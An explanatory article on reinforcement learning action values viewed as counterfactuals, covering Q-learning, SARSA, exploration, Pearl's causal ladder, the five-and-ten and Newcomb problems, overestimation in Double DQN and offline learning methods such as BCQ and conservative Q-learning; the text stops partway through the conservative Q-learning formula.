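# Action values in reinforcement learning as counterfactuals for actions not taken

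## What is an action value, and what makes it a counterfactual?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting on its environment and collecting rewards, without being given the right answers. Many of its methods estimate the value of each available action, meaning how much reward would follow if the agent took it. The estimates for the actions it doesn't take look like answers to the question "what would have happened if?", and philosophers call claims of that sort counterfactuals. Decision theorists, who study how an agent ought to choose, have argued for decades about how to work out such answers. Reinforcement learning agents produce them routinely and seem to work without a settled theory of them.

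### The vocabulary, worked through on one example

A state is the information an agent has when it chooses what to do. An action is one of the choices available in that state, and a reward is the number the environment returns after the action. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each state.

For example, a delivery robot starts every morning at a fork. One way is a road that takes it to the customer for a guaranteed reward of 6. The other way earns nothing immediately and leads to a second state, in front of a raised drawbridge. There the robot can turn back for a reward of 2, or wait. If it waits, it earns 20 for the delivery on the half of all mornings when the bridge comes down in time, and nothing on the other half, when the bridge stays up.

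Rewards arrive at different times, so the theory adds them up into a return: the sum of rewards from some point on, with later rewards counted at a discount. If γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount is meant to keep the sum finite when the interaction never ends and to favour rewards that come soon (survey *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A discount factor of 0.9 also amounts to assuming that the interaction has a 10 percent chance of ending at each step. With that factor, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 on a morning when the robot goes to the bridge, waits and gets across, and 6 on a morning when it takes the road.

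The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following a stated policy afterwards. The state value is the expected return from following the policy from that state, which equals the average of the action values, each weighted by its probability under the policy. The advantage is the action value minus the state value. Suppose the robot's policy is to take the road 80 percent of the time and, at the bridge, to toss a coin between waiting and turning back. Waiting is worth 10 on average and turning back 2, so being at the bridge is worth 6. Heading there from the fork is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, because the return is discounted by one step. Taking the road is worth 6, so the fork itself is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5.4 = 5.88.

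| State | Action | Action value | State value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | Take the road | 6 | 5.88 | +0.12 |
| Fork | Go to the bridge | 5.4 | 5.88 | −0.48 |
| At the bridge | Wait | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| At the bridge | Turn back | 2 | 6 | −4 |

An action value depends on the policy followed afterwards, so it is incomplete unless that policy is specified. If the robot always waited instead of tossing the coin, the value of going to the bridge would rise from 5.4 to 9 and exceed the value of taking the road, even though nothing about the road or the bridge had changed.

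The technical report on the language model *Limite 1B* (2026) applies the same definitions to training on text. The state is the query plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the discount factor is 1, so a reward at the end of the answer counts in full at every earlier step.

### Why an agent needs numbers for actions it will not take

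A reward is evidence about the action that earned it, but not about whether another action would have earned more. A robot that takes the road every morning can learn to any precision that the road is worth 6 without learning whether it should take the road. To decide that, it also needs estimates of what the other routes are worth.

An agent that has a model of its environment, meaning the probabilities and rewards set out above, can compute the missing numbers as in the table. Without a model, it has to estimate them. The simplest way is to add up the returns that followed an action and divide by the number of times the agent took it. For an action it has never taken, this gives 0 divided by 0, and the usual fix is to use a default value such as 0. The robot then compares 6 with 0, takes the road, and never gathers the evidence that would correct the default. One unlucky trial has the same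 effect. If the robot once went to the bridge, waited and got nothing, its estimate for the bridge is 0, and it will not go back if it always picks the highest estimate.

The remedy is exploration, which means taking actions that do not look best in order to learn their value. The most common method is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent chooses at random with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With epsilon at 10 percent and two actions, half of the random choices fall on the action that already looked best, so the robot takes the road on 95 percent of mornings and goes to the bridge on 5 percent. Over a thousand mornings it goes to the bridge about fifty times, which is enough to learn that waiting there has a far higher value than turning back, and that going to the bridge has a higher value than taking the road.

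How much better depends on which policy the robot is assumed to follow afterwards. An epsilon-greedy robot that has learned to wait still turns back at random 5 percent of the time, so being at the bridge is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6 to it, and going there from the fork is worth 8.64. An on-policy method estimates this 8.64, the value under the policy the robot is actually running, including its random actions. An off-policy method learns about one policy from data produced by another, so it could use the same data to estimate 9, the value for a robot that always waits, even though no robot has followed that policy. The data must sometimes include the actions that the policy being learned about would take. If the robot had turned back every time it reached the bridge, its data could not show what waiting earns.

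### Three questions that all get called counterfactual

Suppose the robot took the road on Tuesday and earned 6, and its owner asks what would have happened at the bridge. Her question could mean any of three things.

She may want to know what happens on average when a robot goes to the bridge, which is a question about an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual, which the short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* lays out. Association is about what we observe, such as that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention is about the effects of an action, such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles the price. Old sales data alone isn't enough to predict this, since customers may respond to the new price in ways they never had reason to before.

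An action value looks like a mere association because it is defined as the expected return *given* a state and an action. Whether it also tells us what return the action would produce depends on how the agent gets its data. When the robot picks the bridge at random, its choice has nothing to do with whether the bridge is working that day, so the average return is what going to the bridge produces. Suppose the log came instead from a human driver who listened to the traffic bulletin and went to the bridge only on mornings when it was working. Every bridge trip in that log has a return of 18, so a learner that averaged the log would value the trip at 18, while a robot that went there every morning and waited would average 9. The state the learner recorded left out what the bulletin reported, which determined both the driver's choice and the result.

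The owner may instead be asking about Tuesday itself. On that morning the bridge either would have come down in time or would not, so the answer for a robot that waits is 18 or 0, not 9. Pearl reserves the word counterfactual for this kind of question. Wang et al. make the same distinction in a review of frameworks for causal inference, where an interventional question concerns an action applied to a whole population, without conditioning on what actually occurred, and a counterfactual question concerns the same individual given what did occur. Experiments do not settle counterfactual questions. A trial can show how often aspirin relieves headaches, but nobody can go back and withhold the aspirin from a patient who took it. Bareinboim et al. (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, state a general theorem that data from one rung of the ladder virtually always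 leave questions on the higher rungs undetermined.

To settle the question about Tuesday, we need a model that separates the fixed workings of the world from the day's chance events, so that we can hold the chance events still and change only the action. Statisticians call this a structural equation model. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, bases his account of choice on such models and treats an individual agent as one particular setting of all the chance terms, so that each action has a single definite outcome. Choosing by the outcome on a particular day can earn more reward than choosing by the average. A robot that always goes to the bridge and waits averages 9. A robot that knew each morning what the bridge was about to do would go there on the good days and take the road on the bad ones, for an average of (18 + 6) / 2 = 12. Sjölander proves more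 generally that agents who maximize their own counterfactual outcome do at least as well as agents who take whatever is best on average in the population, provided that their models are correct and that their way of deciding affects the outcome only through the action. The second condition fails in Newcomb's problem, discussed below.

Action values give the expected result of an intervention, averaged over everything the state leaves out. A designer can bring them closer to the counterfactual for a particular case by adding information to the state. For example, a robot that receives the traffic bulletin will learn separate values for good and bad mornings. But the values are still averages over cases the agent can't tell apart.

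Without the random trials, the robot's program is a fixed calculation. Given the fork and its stored estimates, it must output "road", just as 2 + 2 must equal 4. The owner could still ask what would follow if this same program output "bridge". The answer would be a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it does not in fact give. For the two earlier questions about the bridge, we can imagine pushing the robot the other way from outside, without changing its calculation. Here we suppose that the calculation itself came out differently, which cannot happen.

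The difference between changing a robot's action and changing its program's output matters when something else in the world runs the same calculation. Suppose a second robot with the same program and the same estimates is at a fork across town. Pushing one robot towards its bridge leaves the other on the road, but if the program's output were different, both robots would go to their bridges. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, ask whether each of two such machines should act as though its decision steered both. They do not think anyone has a satisfactory general answer. Conditional probability does not provide one, because the probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, which is 0/0 for an action the agent is certain not to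 take. The robot with no recorded bridge trips had the same problem of dividing 0 by 0, but it could collect the missing data, whereas an agent that has worked out its own output has proved that it will not take the other action.

### The five-and-ten problem and Newcomb's problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it can reason about its own program. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant describe, it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that with enough time to search the agent will prove that taking the $10 would yield $0, and so it takes the $5. The statement it proves is true in logic because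 the agent never takes the $10, and an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual, meaning a false belief about an action that survives because it stops the agent from taking that action. The robot with one bad morning at the bridge was in a similar position, but its false belief came from bad luck, and a few more trips would correct it. A false belief about the worse option does not cause this problem. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a person who knows she will take the $10 may have some absurd idea of what taking the $5 would involve, and she still ends up with the $10.

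Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, adds a predictor, which here means any part of the environment whose behaviour depends on what the agent is expected to do. The agent will receive a closed box and may also take an open box containing $1,000. Beforehand, a highly accurate predictor has forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. Nozick saw that two reasonable arguments conflict here. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, agents who leave the open box receive $990,000 on average, and those who take it receive $11,000. But the $1,000,000 is already in the closed box or it is not, and in both cases taking the open box adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the expected outcome *given* that the agent takes them, which Pearl calls seeing, so it recommends leaving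 the open box. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they bring about, which Pearl calls doing. It recommends taking both boxes, because nothing the agent does now can change the contents of the closed one.

Sjölander compares methods of deciding rather than individual actions, and asks which theory a policy-maker should impose on a whole population. The answer depends on how much the agents' theory itself affects the forecast. With the sums above, and on his assumptions, agents earn more under causal decision theory only if imposing it instead of evidential decision theory raises the chance of a "takes both" forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

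A robot that learns by averaging over trials can find out that the $10 is worth $10 by picking it up now and then, without proving anything about its own program. But the drawbridge calculations assumed, as the standard theory does, that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The bridge followed the same schedule whatever the robot's policy was. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the closed box depend on how the agent is disposed to choose, so an average over past trials may stop being accurate once the agent acts on it. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant doubt that random trials always teach an agent the right lesson, though they see no other guarantee that it will learn realistic counterfactuals at all. It is therefore unclear whether learned action values remove the need for a theory of counterfactuals, or whether they work only where the agent's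 policy affects the environment solely through its actions.

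## How does Q-learning value an action the agent did not take?

Q-learning estimates the value of taking each action and then following the best policy, using trials and no model of the environment. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each action in each state and corrects one entry after every step. Christopher Watkins proposed the method in 1989, and *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gave a detailed proof that the estimates converge to the true values.

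### One step, two possible updates

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then changes the table entry for a in s:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) − old Q(s, a)]

The reward r is the only new evidence in the formula. The term max Q(s′, ·) is the table's highest estimate for any action in s′, and it stands in for all later rewards. The discount factor γ shrinks it, as before. The sum r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) is the target, and the term in brackets is the difference between the target and the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference the agent corrects in one step.

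A closely related method, SARSA, takes its name from the five items in its update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Its formula differs in one term:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here a′ is the action that the agent actually takes in s′.

An agent moves from s to s′ and gets no reward. In its table, the move has a value of 0, and the two actions in s′, b and c, have values of 4 and 10. The agent explores and takes b. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, the SARSA target is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the estimate for the move rises from 0 to 1.8. The Q-learning target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the estimate rises from 0 to 4.5.

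Q-learning updated the value of the first move as if the agent had then taken c, although it actually took b. Whether the resulting 4.5 can be trusted depends on where c's value of 10 came from. If the agent has taken c many times on earlier visits, the 10 summarizes real results, but if 10 is just the table's initial value, no evidence supports the 4.5.

The evidence need not come from one journey either. Watkins and Dayan note that a recorded step need not begin in the state where the previous one ended. An agent could learn about c in January and about the move from s to s′ in June, and its table would then hold a value for a route it has never travelled from beginning to end.

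SARSA is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy, so if the agent keeps exploring, their estimates end up different, as the two values of the drawbridge trip did. With an epsilon of 10 percent, being in s′ is worth 9.7 on average to the exploring agent, so the SARSA estimate for the first move eventually fluctuates around 0.9 × 9.7 = 8.73, while the Q-learning estimate approaches 9. Expected Sarsa, a variant of SARSA, uses the average of 9.7 directly in the target, so the random choices don't have to average out over many updates. If the policy in that average always takes the best action, the Expected Sarsa formula becomes the Q-learning formula.

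A grid-walking example in *Reinforcement Learning* shows that the difference can matter. The agent has to walk from a start to a goal along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. With epsilon at 10 percent, Q-learning learned the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, and random actions kept sending the agent off the cliff. SARSA learned a longer path away from the edge and collected more reward per attempt. The Q-learning values were right for an agent that never takes a random step, but this agent did. If epsilon shrinks gradually to zero, both methods learn the shortest path.

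Taking the maximum also introduces an error. If all the actions in a state are worth the same and the estimates are noisy, the highest estimate will be too high on average, because noise usually pushes at least one estimate above the true value. *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a choice between stopping for a reward of 0 and moving to a state with many actions, each of which gives a reward that averages −0.1 but varies widely. Moving on is always a mistake, but the Q-learning agent at first did it far more often than it stopped. Double Q-learning largely removes the error by keeping two tables that learn from separate trials, using one to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value.

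### What the convergence theorem requires

Watkins and Dayan prove that, under certain conditions, every entry in the table converges with probability 1 to the optimal action value Q*(s, a), which is the action value under the best policy. Always taking the action with the highest estimate therefore becomes optimal in the limit, a step that *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) includes in its version of the proof. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) verified the convergence result by computer, using the Lean 4 theorem prover.

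The environment must have finitely many states and actions and be Markov, meaning that the average reward and the probabilities of the next states depend only on the present state and action. Every trial of an action in a given state then samples the same distribution, regardless of when the agent tries it or which policy it follows, so the estimates have a fixed value to approach. Rewards must also be bounded. With a discount factor below 1, this keeps returns finite and means that rewards far in the future add almost nothing to them.

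The agent must store its estimates in a table, so that correcting one entry does not change the others. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge with other ways of representing the values, which matters because large applications use neural networks.

To guarantee that Q-learning finds an optimal policy, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this condition may look strong, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less when outcomes are random. However many times the robot has waited at the drawbridge in vain, it could just have been unlucky, so if it stops trying after any fixed number of mornings, there is some chance that it will have ranked its actions wrongly. The condition may be impossible to meet if an action can't be undone, for example if the robot wrecks the bridge on its first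 attempt and can't try again.

The last condition concerns the learning rates. For each action in each state, the rates that the agent uses on successive tries must satisfy

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

Because the learning rates have an infinite sum, an estimate can move any distance from its starting value. Suppose an agent used rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for an action that always pays $10. These rates add up to only 1, so an estimate that started at 0 would level off at about $7.11. Because the sum of the squared rates is finite, later corrections become small enough for the estimate to settle. A constant rate of 0.5 violates this second condition. The robot's estimate for waiting at the bridge would jump from 10 to 15 after a good morning, drop to 7.5 after a bad one, and keep jumping. A plain average over all tries satisfies both conditions because it is equivalent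 to using rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

Few people use such rates in practice. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, learning with them often converges very slowly or needs a lot of tuning, while a constant rate lets the estimates follow a changing environment. The theorem therefore describes an idealized learner. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* notes that even this learner's data needs grow faster with the planning horizon than necessary, and faster than those of methods that build a model and plan with it.

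Watkins and Dayan's proof of the theorem also explains what a Q-learning estimate is before it has converged. Suppose the agent writes each step on a card (state, action, reward, next state, learning rate) and stacks the cards in order, newest on top, with the starting values on a card at the bottom. A player then uses the deck to simulate the world. To take action a in state s, she searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's learning rate. On heads, she collects the reward, moves to the next state written on the card and continues with the cards below it. On tails, she throws the card away and keeps looking. If she reaches the bottom, she collects the starting value and the game ends.

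Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-learning estimates are exactly the optimal action values in this game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transitions approach those of the real environment, so the estimates approach the true values. At any stage, the estimate for an action the agent did not take is therefore correct for the game, which is built from the agent's own records.

### A learner that never picks up the $10

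Suppose a Q-learning agent chooses repeatedly between the two bills from the five-and-ten problem. Nothing follows either choice, so the target is just the money received. Both estimates start at 0, and the agent happens to take the $5 first. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for the $5 rises to 2.5, while its estimate for the $10 stays at 0. A purely greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, takes the $5 again. That estimate rises to 3.75 and keeps climbing towards 5, so the agent never takes the $10.

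The proof-searching agent of the previous section also took the $5, but its false belief about the $10 followed from a fact about its own program, whereas the learner's comes from having no record of taking the $10. The learner is like a player in the card game who searches a deck of only $5 cards for a $10 card and collects the 0 at the bottom.

The greedy learner can't discover its error, because the bill it takes is worth what it predicts. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly faces the same set of choices. They use the term "decoy" for a false model of the rewards in which an inferior action looks best and that action's reward is predicted correctly. An example is the belief that the $5 bill is worth $5 and the $10 bill is worth nothing. They prove that if the learner's assumptions allow a decoy, a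 greedy learner that starts with one noisy sample of each action has some chance, possibly a very small one, of getting stuck forever. If the assumptions rule out decoys, the greedy learner's average loss per round shrinks to zero. For example, an agent that knew the two bills were worth $15 in total would only need to learn that one was worth $5 to know that it should take the other. They also find that most of the standard problems without side information allow decoys.

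When rewards are noisy, a greedy learner can settle on a worse action even after trying every action once. *Reinforcement Learning* reports a test on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten actions each, in which the greedy method found the best action in only about a third. In the rest, its first samples of the best action were disappointing and it never tried that action again.

Epsilon-greedy choice fixes this. With epsilon at 10 percent, the agent picks up the $10 on one turn in twenty, on average. The first time it does, its estimate for the $10 bill jumps from 0 to 5, slightly more than its estimate for the $5 bill, which has been approaching 5 from below. From then on the $10 is the greedy choice. The agent still takes the $5 on 5 percent of turns, so it earns $9.75 on average instead of $10. Reducing epsilon over time recovers most of the difference.

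High initial estimates can also make the agent try both bills, without any randomness. If both estimates start at 20, the estimate for whichever bill a greedy agent takes falls, so it switches to the other. This continues until its estimate for the $5 bill drops below 10, after which it stays with the $10. *Reinforcement Learning* calls these optimistic initial values and treats them as a useful trick for problems that don't change. The extra exploration stops once the estimates have come down, so it would not help the agent notice if someone later swapped the bills.

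### Why a random choice counts as an experiment

The learner that averaged the human driver's log was misled by the traffic bulletin, a hidden factor of the kind causal researchers call an unmeasured confounder. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example with a larger error, in which an action has an average reward of 0 in a log of someone else's choices, although an agent that chose it deliberately would earn 0.4 on average.

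They also prove that the problem disappears when an agent learns from carrying out its own policy, because its choices then depend only on the state it has recorded and its own random draws, so no hidden factor can affect them. This holds for greedy choices too, so the greedy learner's estimate for the $5 bill is good evidence about the $5 bill. But greedy choice doesn't provide data on the alternatives, and epsilon-greedy choice does.

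*Active and Passive Causal Inference Learning* (2023) treats epsilon-greedy choice as a randomized controlled trial, the standard method for testing medicines, that randomizes only occasionally. In its example, an expert makes the remaining decisions. The expert may know things that are missing from the record, so the procedure estimates an action's effect from the randomized decisions alone. With an epsilon of 1 percent, ten thousand decisions would include about a hundred usable ones.

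### The question that a converged value answers

Once Q-learning has converged, the table entry for action a in state s is the total reward the agent would collect on average if it took a now, whatever its policy recommends, and acted optimally from the next step on. The entry describes the effect of an intervention, not what would have happened on a particular past occasion.

When an epsilon-greedy agent picks up the $10, its program has received a random number that makes "take the $10" the correct output. The trial shows what follows when the same program gets a different random number. No trial of this kind tests the logical counterfactual, which is what would follow if the program had ranked the two bills differently on the same input.

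Q-learning's value for an action the agent did not take is right only if the environment responds to that action in the same way under any policy. Bareinboim and colleagues use this assumption when they derive the action value. They start from the probabilities of the next states under a particular policy, then replace them with the probabilities that follow from the action alone, regardless of the policy. This is valid in a Markov environment because the mechanisms that produce rewards and next states stay the same when the policy changes.

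Q-learning relies on this replacement in every update. The agent learns what the $10 bill is worth from the few turns when it takes the bill by chance, then uses that value to predict the income of an agent that takes it every time. The prediction is correct as long as the bill is on the table regardless of how often the agent tends to take it. If a predictor decides whether to put the bill there based on that tendency, the theorem's assumption of a fixed environment no longer holds.

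## How reliable is the value of an action that was never tried?

The convergence theorem assumes that the agent keeps its estimates in a table and tries every action in every state infinitely often. A program that learns a video game from the screen can do neither, because it encounters far more images than any table could list. It has to estimate the values of most actions without having tried them in the same state. It usually does this by function approximation, which means computing values with a trained function, such as a neural network, that generalizes from tried to untried cases.

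### How a network values something it has no data on

The deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari 2600 games this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes a network with about 1.5 million adjustable weights that takes the last four frames as input and outputs one value for each action. The program stores its recent steps in a memory, draws samples from it, and adjusts the weights so that the output for each recorded action moves towards the Q-learning target.

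A network, unlike a table, uses most of the same weights for all states and actions, so a correction after one trial also changes the values of similar images and of other actions. The network therefore outputs a value for every action, including those the agent has never taken. Averaging past returns gives 0/0 for an untried action, which shows that data is missing, but a network's output looks the same whether it is based on thousands of trials or none.

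The value of an untried action is likely to be reliable when the untried case resembles tried ones in the ways that affect the return. A robot that has waited at many drawbridges can probably value waiting at a new one. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how far a DQN's learning carries over by starting it from positions that a human expert had reached. They scored each game on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player's result is 100 percent. The median score over 49 games fell from 93.5 percent from the usual starting positions to 47.5 percent from the human ones, although the games from human positions also ran for up to 30 minutes instead of 5.

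Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, give a small example of how generalization can fail. We can picture it as a vending machine that is either full or empty. Selling from a full machine earns 1 and leaves it empty, refilling an empty machine earns nothing and leaves it full, and any other choice earns nothing. The learner has two records, one sale from a full machine and one refill of an empty one, and the best policy would make the same choices. Instead of using a network, the learner values an action in a new state by averaging the recorded cases of that action. Since each action has only one record, it gets the same value in both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, selling is worth 5.26 and refilling 4.74, which is correct for the recorded cases. But the learner also values selling from an empty machine at 5.26, so it never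 refills.

### How the maximum picks out the errors that flatter

Noise makes the maximum in the Q-learning target too high on average, as in the earlier choice between stopping and moving on. Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 1. The highest estimate then averages about 1.54. Van Hasselt and colleagues found in simulations with such errors that the bias grows with the number of actions. For errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, they prove that the average bias with *m* actions is (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1), which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

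The update then spreads the error to earlier states. An action that earns nothing and leads to this state gets a target of 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39, although its true value is 0. If the previous state also has ten such actions, each with its own new error, the highest estimate there averages 1.39 + 1.54 = 2.93. One state further back it averages 4.17, and over a long chain it approaches 15.4, even though the agent can never earn anything.

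With a table and unlimited trials, the errors and the resulting bias would shrink. A network's errors need not shrink, and they can arise without any randomness. Van Hasselt and colleagues show this with ten actions that all have the same true value in any given state. For each action, they fitted a curve to the exact true values at whole-number states from −6 to 6, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The ten curves were wrong in different places, and at almost every state the highest curve was above the true value. More flexible curves fitted the given points better but made larger errors in the gaps, which increased the overestimate.

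Overestimation does no harm if it is the same for every action, since adding 10 to all the values leaves their order unchanged. In practice the errors differ between actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated its future score in all 49 Atari games they tested. It still played Pong perfectly, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores fell during training when the estimates began to rise sharply.

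### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

Double Q-learning avoids the upward bias with its two separately trained sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂. When it updates Q₁, the target is

r + γ × Q₂(s′, the action with the highest Q₁ in s′)

In the example with ten worthless actions, Q₁ still selects the action it overestimates most, but Q₂'s error for that action is independent of the choice and averages 0, so the target is right on average.

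Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to the DQN with one small change. A DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, the target network, and updates it at intervals so that the targets don't change at every step. In Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the older copy estimates its value. The median score across games rose from 93.5 to 114.7 percent of the human result with the usual starting positions, and from 47.5 to 88.4 percent with starting positions taken from human play. In Centipede, however, the score fell from 63 to 21 percent.

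Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation because the older copy of a network shares most of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that it still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games, the exception being Montezuma's Revenge. Their own method trains two value functions, each on targets that the other helps to compute. It reduced overestimation in 42 of the games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47. Reducing overestimation further did not improve performance. Giving each value function its own network lowered overestimation much more, often causing underestimation, but this version's advantage over Double DQN was 23 percent, compared with 31 percent for the version with shared layers. Separating the training data as well lowered overestimation again and made this version perform substantially worse.

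Double estimation also depends on data. If nobody has tried an action, two networks may value it differently, but neither value is based on a trial of it.

### Learning from a fixed set of data

An agent that learns only from a fixed log cannot try the actions missing from it. This setting is called offline or batch reinforcement learning, and it matters where trials are expensive or dangerous. Q-learning is off-policy, so in principle it can learn from data collected by any policy. Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this holds when a neural network estimates the action values.

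Their task was to control a simulated hopping robot. They used DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for actions that vary continuously, such as the force at a joint. One network estimates action values, and another learns to output the action that the value network rates highest. Each learner had to work from one of three data sets and could not act for itself:

- all the steps that another agent had taken over a million steps of training, with a lot of random variation in its actions
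- the steps of an agent that was learning at the same time, so that the two had the same data throughout
- a million steps recorded from an agent that had already learned the task

In all three tests the learner performed much worse than the agent that produced the data. This happened in every trial of the simultaneous test, even though both agents used the same algorithm on the same data. The result with the expert's data is the most telling, since the learner could have done well by copying the recorded actions. Instead, it soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates grew out of control.

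Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause extrapolation error, meaning that the network assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs missing from the data. They list three sources of this error: data for an action may be missing, the log may contain too few steps to estimate how often each outcome follows, and training may concentrate on situations that the learned policy would rarely encounter.

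They also prove that Q-learning that stores its values in a table and learns from a fixed log finds the correct values for an imaginary environment, in which every unrecorded action ends the episode and gives that action's starting estimate as its reward. Watkins and Dayan's card game similarly gave the player the starting value at the bottom of the deck. If the real environment has no randomness, the log is guaranteed to give a policy's exact value, whatever the rewards are, only when it contains every action the policy would take in every state the policy would reach.

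A network can do well offline when the logged data covers the relevant states and actions. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG learned two simple tasks, including swinging up a pendulum, from only 5,000 steps of purely random actions. The tasks were small enough for random actions to reach most of the relevant states.

### The passive learner

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find out which part of the process causes the failure. They based their design on a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who linked two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only that kitten developed adequate vision.

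Ostrovski and colleagues trained pairs of Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games. In each pair, the active agent learned from its own play. The passive agent started from different random weights and trained on the same batches of data in the same order, but played only when tested. It generally failed to learn to play adequately. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent typically took, but after 100 million steps their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75 percent of states. In about 12 games, the passive network also strongly overestimated some values, and the errors grew with training.

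Spreading errors through the updates amplified the problem but did not cause it. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent on targets computed by the active network, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but it still failed in all but the easiest games.

In a stricter test, both agents started with the same weights. The researchers trained an agent normally, copied it, and froze the original, which kept playing to generate data for the copy. The copy began as a good player and trained on data from its own starting policy, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed even when the researchers replaced Q-learning with plain regression on the returns the frozen agent had received, so that the targets included neither a maximum over actions nor the copy's own estimates. The copy then predicted the returns of the recorded actions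 well. But it still chose the action with the highest predicted value each time it acted, so its behavior depended on errors about rarely recorded actions.

The passive agent's performance depended on how freely its network could generalize, as well as on the data. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network and trained only that layer, it played about as well as the active agent. More training on the same data made the ordinary passive agent worse.

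The passive agent came closer to matching the active agent when the active agent explored more, because the data then contained more of the actions that did not look best. Training the passive agent partly on its own experience helped even more. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 percent of its training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did.

### Why acting on a wrong value corrects it

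A network's overestimate can lead an agent to try an action, as optimistic initial values do. If a network values a familiar $5 bill at $5 and an untried $10 bill at $30, a greedy agent takes the $10 bill, receives $10, and lowers its estimate. If an estimate is too low, like that of the learner that never picked up the $10, the agent has to explore to correct it.

Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that extrapolation errors may even be useful to an agent that keeps acting, since they lead it to explore where it knows little. Van Hasselt and colleagues are more doubtful, because deliberate optimism adds a bonus to actions whose values are uncertain, whereas a DQN's overestimates appear after updates, in values that seem well established. In their Atari experiments, scores fell as overestimates rose, which supports their doubt. An agent can correct an action's value by trying the action, but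 updates may have spread the error to other states before then.

An offline learner can't try the action to correct its value, so a false value of $30 stays at $30. This error does more damage than others because the finished policy will take the $10 bill only because it overvalues it, and in a harsher example the action would be worth nothing. Online Q-learning can work well with a network that gives poor values to untried actions, as long as the agent tries the actions whose values are too high and learns from the result.

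### Lowering the values of unseen actions

If an offline learner can't test its estimates, its designer can stop it from relying on them. In BCQ, a method by Fujimoto and colleagues, one network learns to propose actions like those in the log, and the learner adjusts the proposals slightly and picks the one with the highest value. BCQ was the only method they tested that matched or beat the agent behind the data in every task. In one task, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and noisily the rest, and BCQ clearly outperformed it. They also trained a policy to prefer actions on which an ensemble of networks agreed, which made the value estimates more stable but did not keep the learner to the expert's actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later reported that BCQ greatly outperformed earlier offline methods that use neural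 networks, but that existing offline methods trained on data from a single policy had failed to outperform that policy.

Conservative Q-learning changes the values instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the network to make the following sum as small as possible:

α × (average value of the policy's actions − average value of the recorded actions) + ½ × average squared difference between value and target

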